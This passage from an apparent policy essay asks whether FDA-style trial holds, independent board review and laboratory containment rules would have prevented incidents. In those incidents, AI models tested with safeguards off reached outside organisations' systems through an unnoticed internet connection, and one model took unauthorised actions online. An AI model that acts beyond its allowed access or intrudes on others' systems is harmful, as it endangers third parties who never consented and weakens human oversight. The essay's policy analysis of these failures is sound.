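| Information about the product | Earlier models had shown milder recklessness, and the usual safeguards were off |
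| Design of the trial | The instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and live monitoring was inadequate |
| Condition under study | None |
| Subjects' health | None, unless one counts how well outsiders had secured their systems |

Once anyone knew about the open connection, continuing would clearly have been an unreasonable risk. The company could have learned the same things a few days later with the connection closed, so outsiders would have faced danger for almost no benefit.

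Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, without a regulator ordering it to. But the first known incident had happened in January, about six months earlier. The testing partner could also have stopped the tests, but it didn't know about the problem. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. A power to impose a hold would have been useless during those months, because nobody who might have used it knew there was a reason to.

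A hold power could have been more useful after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic chose to check its own tests two days later, but other companies were free to continue theirs. A regulator could have told all developers running similar tests to pause until they had checked their connections. The FDA imposes holds on particular trials, so a regulator with the same power would have had to issue several, but one serious failure in a common method would have been a good reason to examine the other tests that used it.

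### What a trial regime would have asked for

Under rules like those for a significant-risk device, an independent board would have reviewed the developer's plan and risk analysis before the tests began. The developer would then have had to monitor the tests and stop them within days if it found an unreasonable risk.

Some of this would have helped, since Anthropic concluded that it could have caught the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests live. It has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. But a board that only read the plan would probably have approved it. Everyone involved believed that the models had no internet access, and they would have written that in the plan. Someone would have had to inspect the test system itself to find the mistake.

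Reviewing the written plan in advance might have worked better in another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took unauthorised actions online. A board could have seen that risk in the plan and asked for limits. The case also shows that a trial regime would have to cover government testers as well as companies.

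The greatest difference from a device trial is that the victims were not subjects. They hadn't consented, couldn't withdraw and had nothing to gain from the tests. The FDA's standard refers to the risk to subjects, so as worded it would hardly protect the victims. Their lack of consent makes the risk harder to justify than a similar risk to a volunteer. The risk is also harder to assess in advance, because a model with an open connection could reach almost anyone.

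Laboratory safety rules are a closer precedent on this point, since they are designed to stop something dangerous from escaping. They generally assume scientists know which germ they are handling, while a developer tests a model partly to find out how dangerous it is. A cautious regulator could require the strictest containment for every new model and relax it after the first test results.

A hold on security tests could also do harm if a regulator used it alone. The FDA can halt a device trial without encouraging the maker to skip it, because the maker usually can't sell a high-risk device without the results. Carpenter and Ezell argue that required tests and the power to refuse a product reinforce each other. AI developers mostly don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. Some hold back a model voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2026 when tests raised doubts about whether its latest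 model would stay within its permissions. But if a regulator halted a developer's tests, the developer could release the model without finishing them, and the public would then be using a model that nobody had properly tested.
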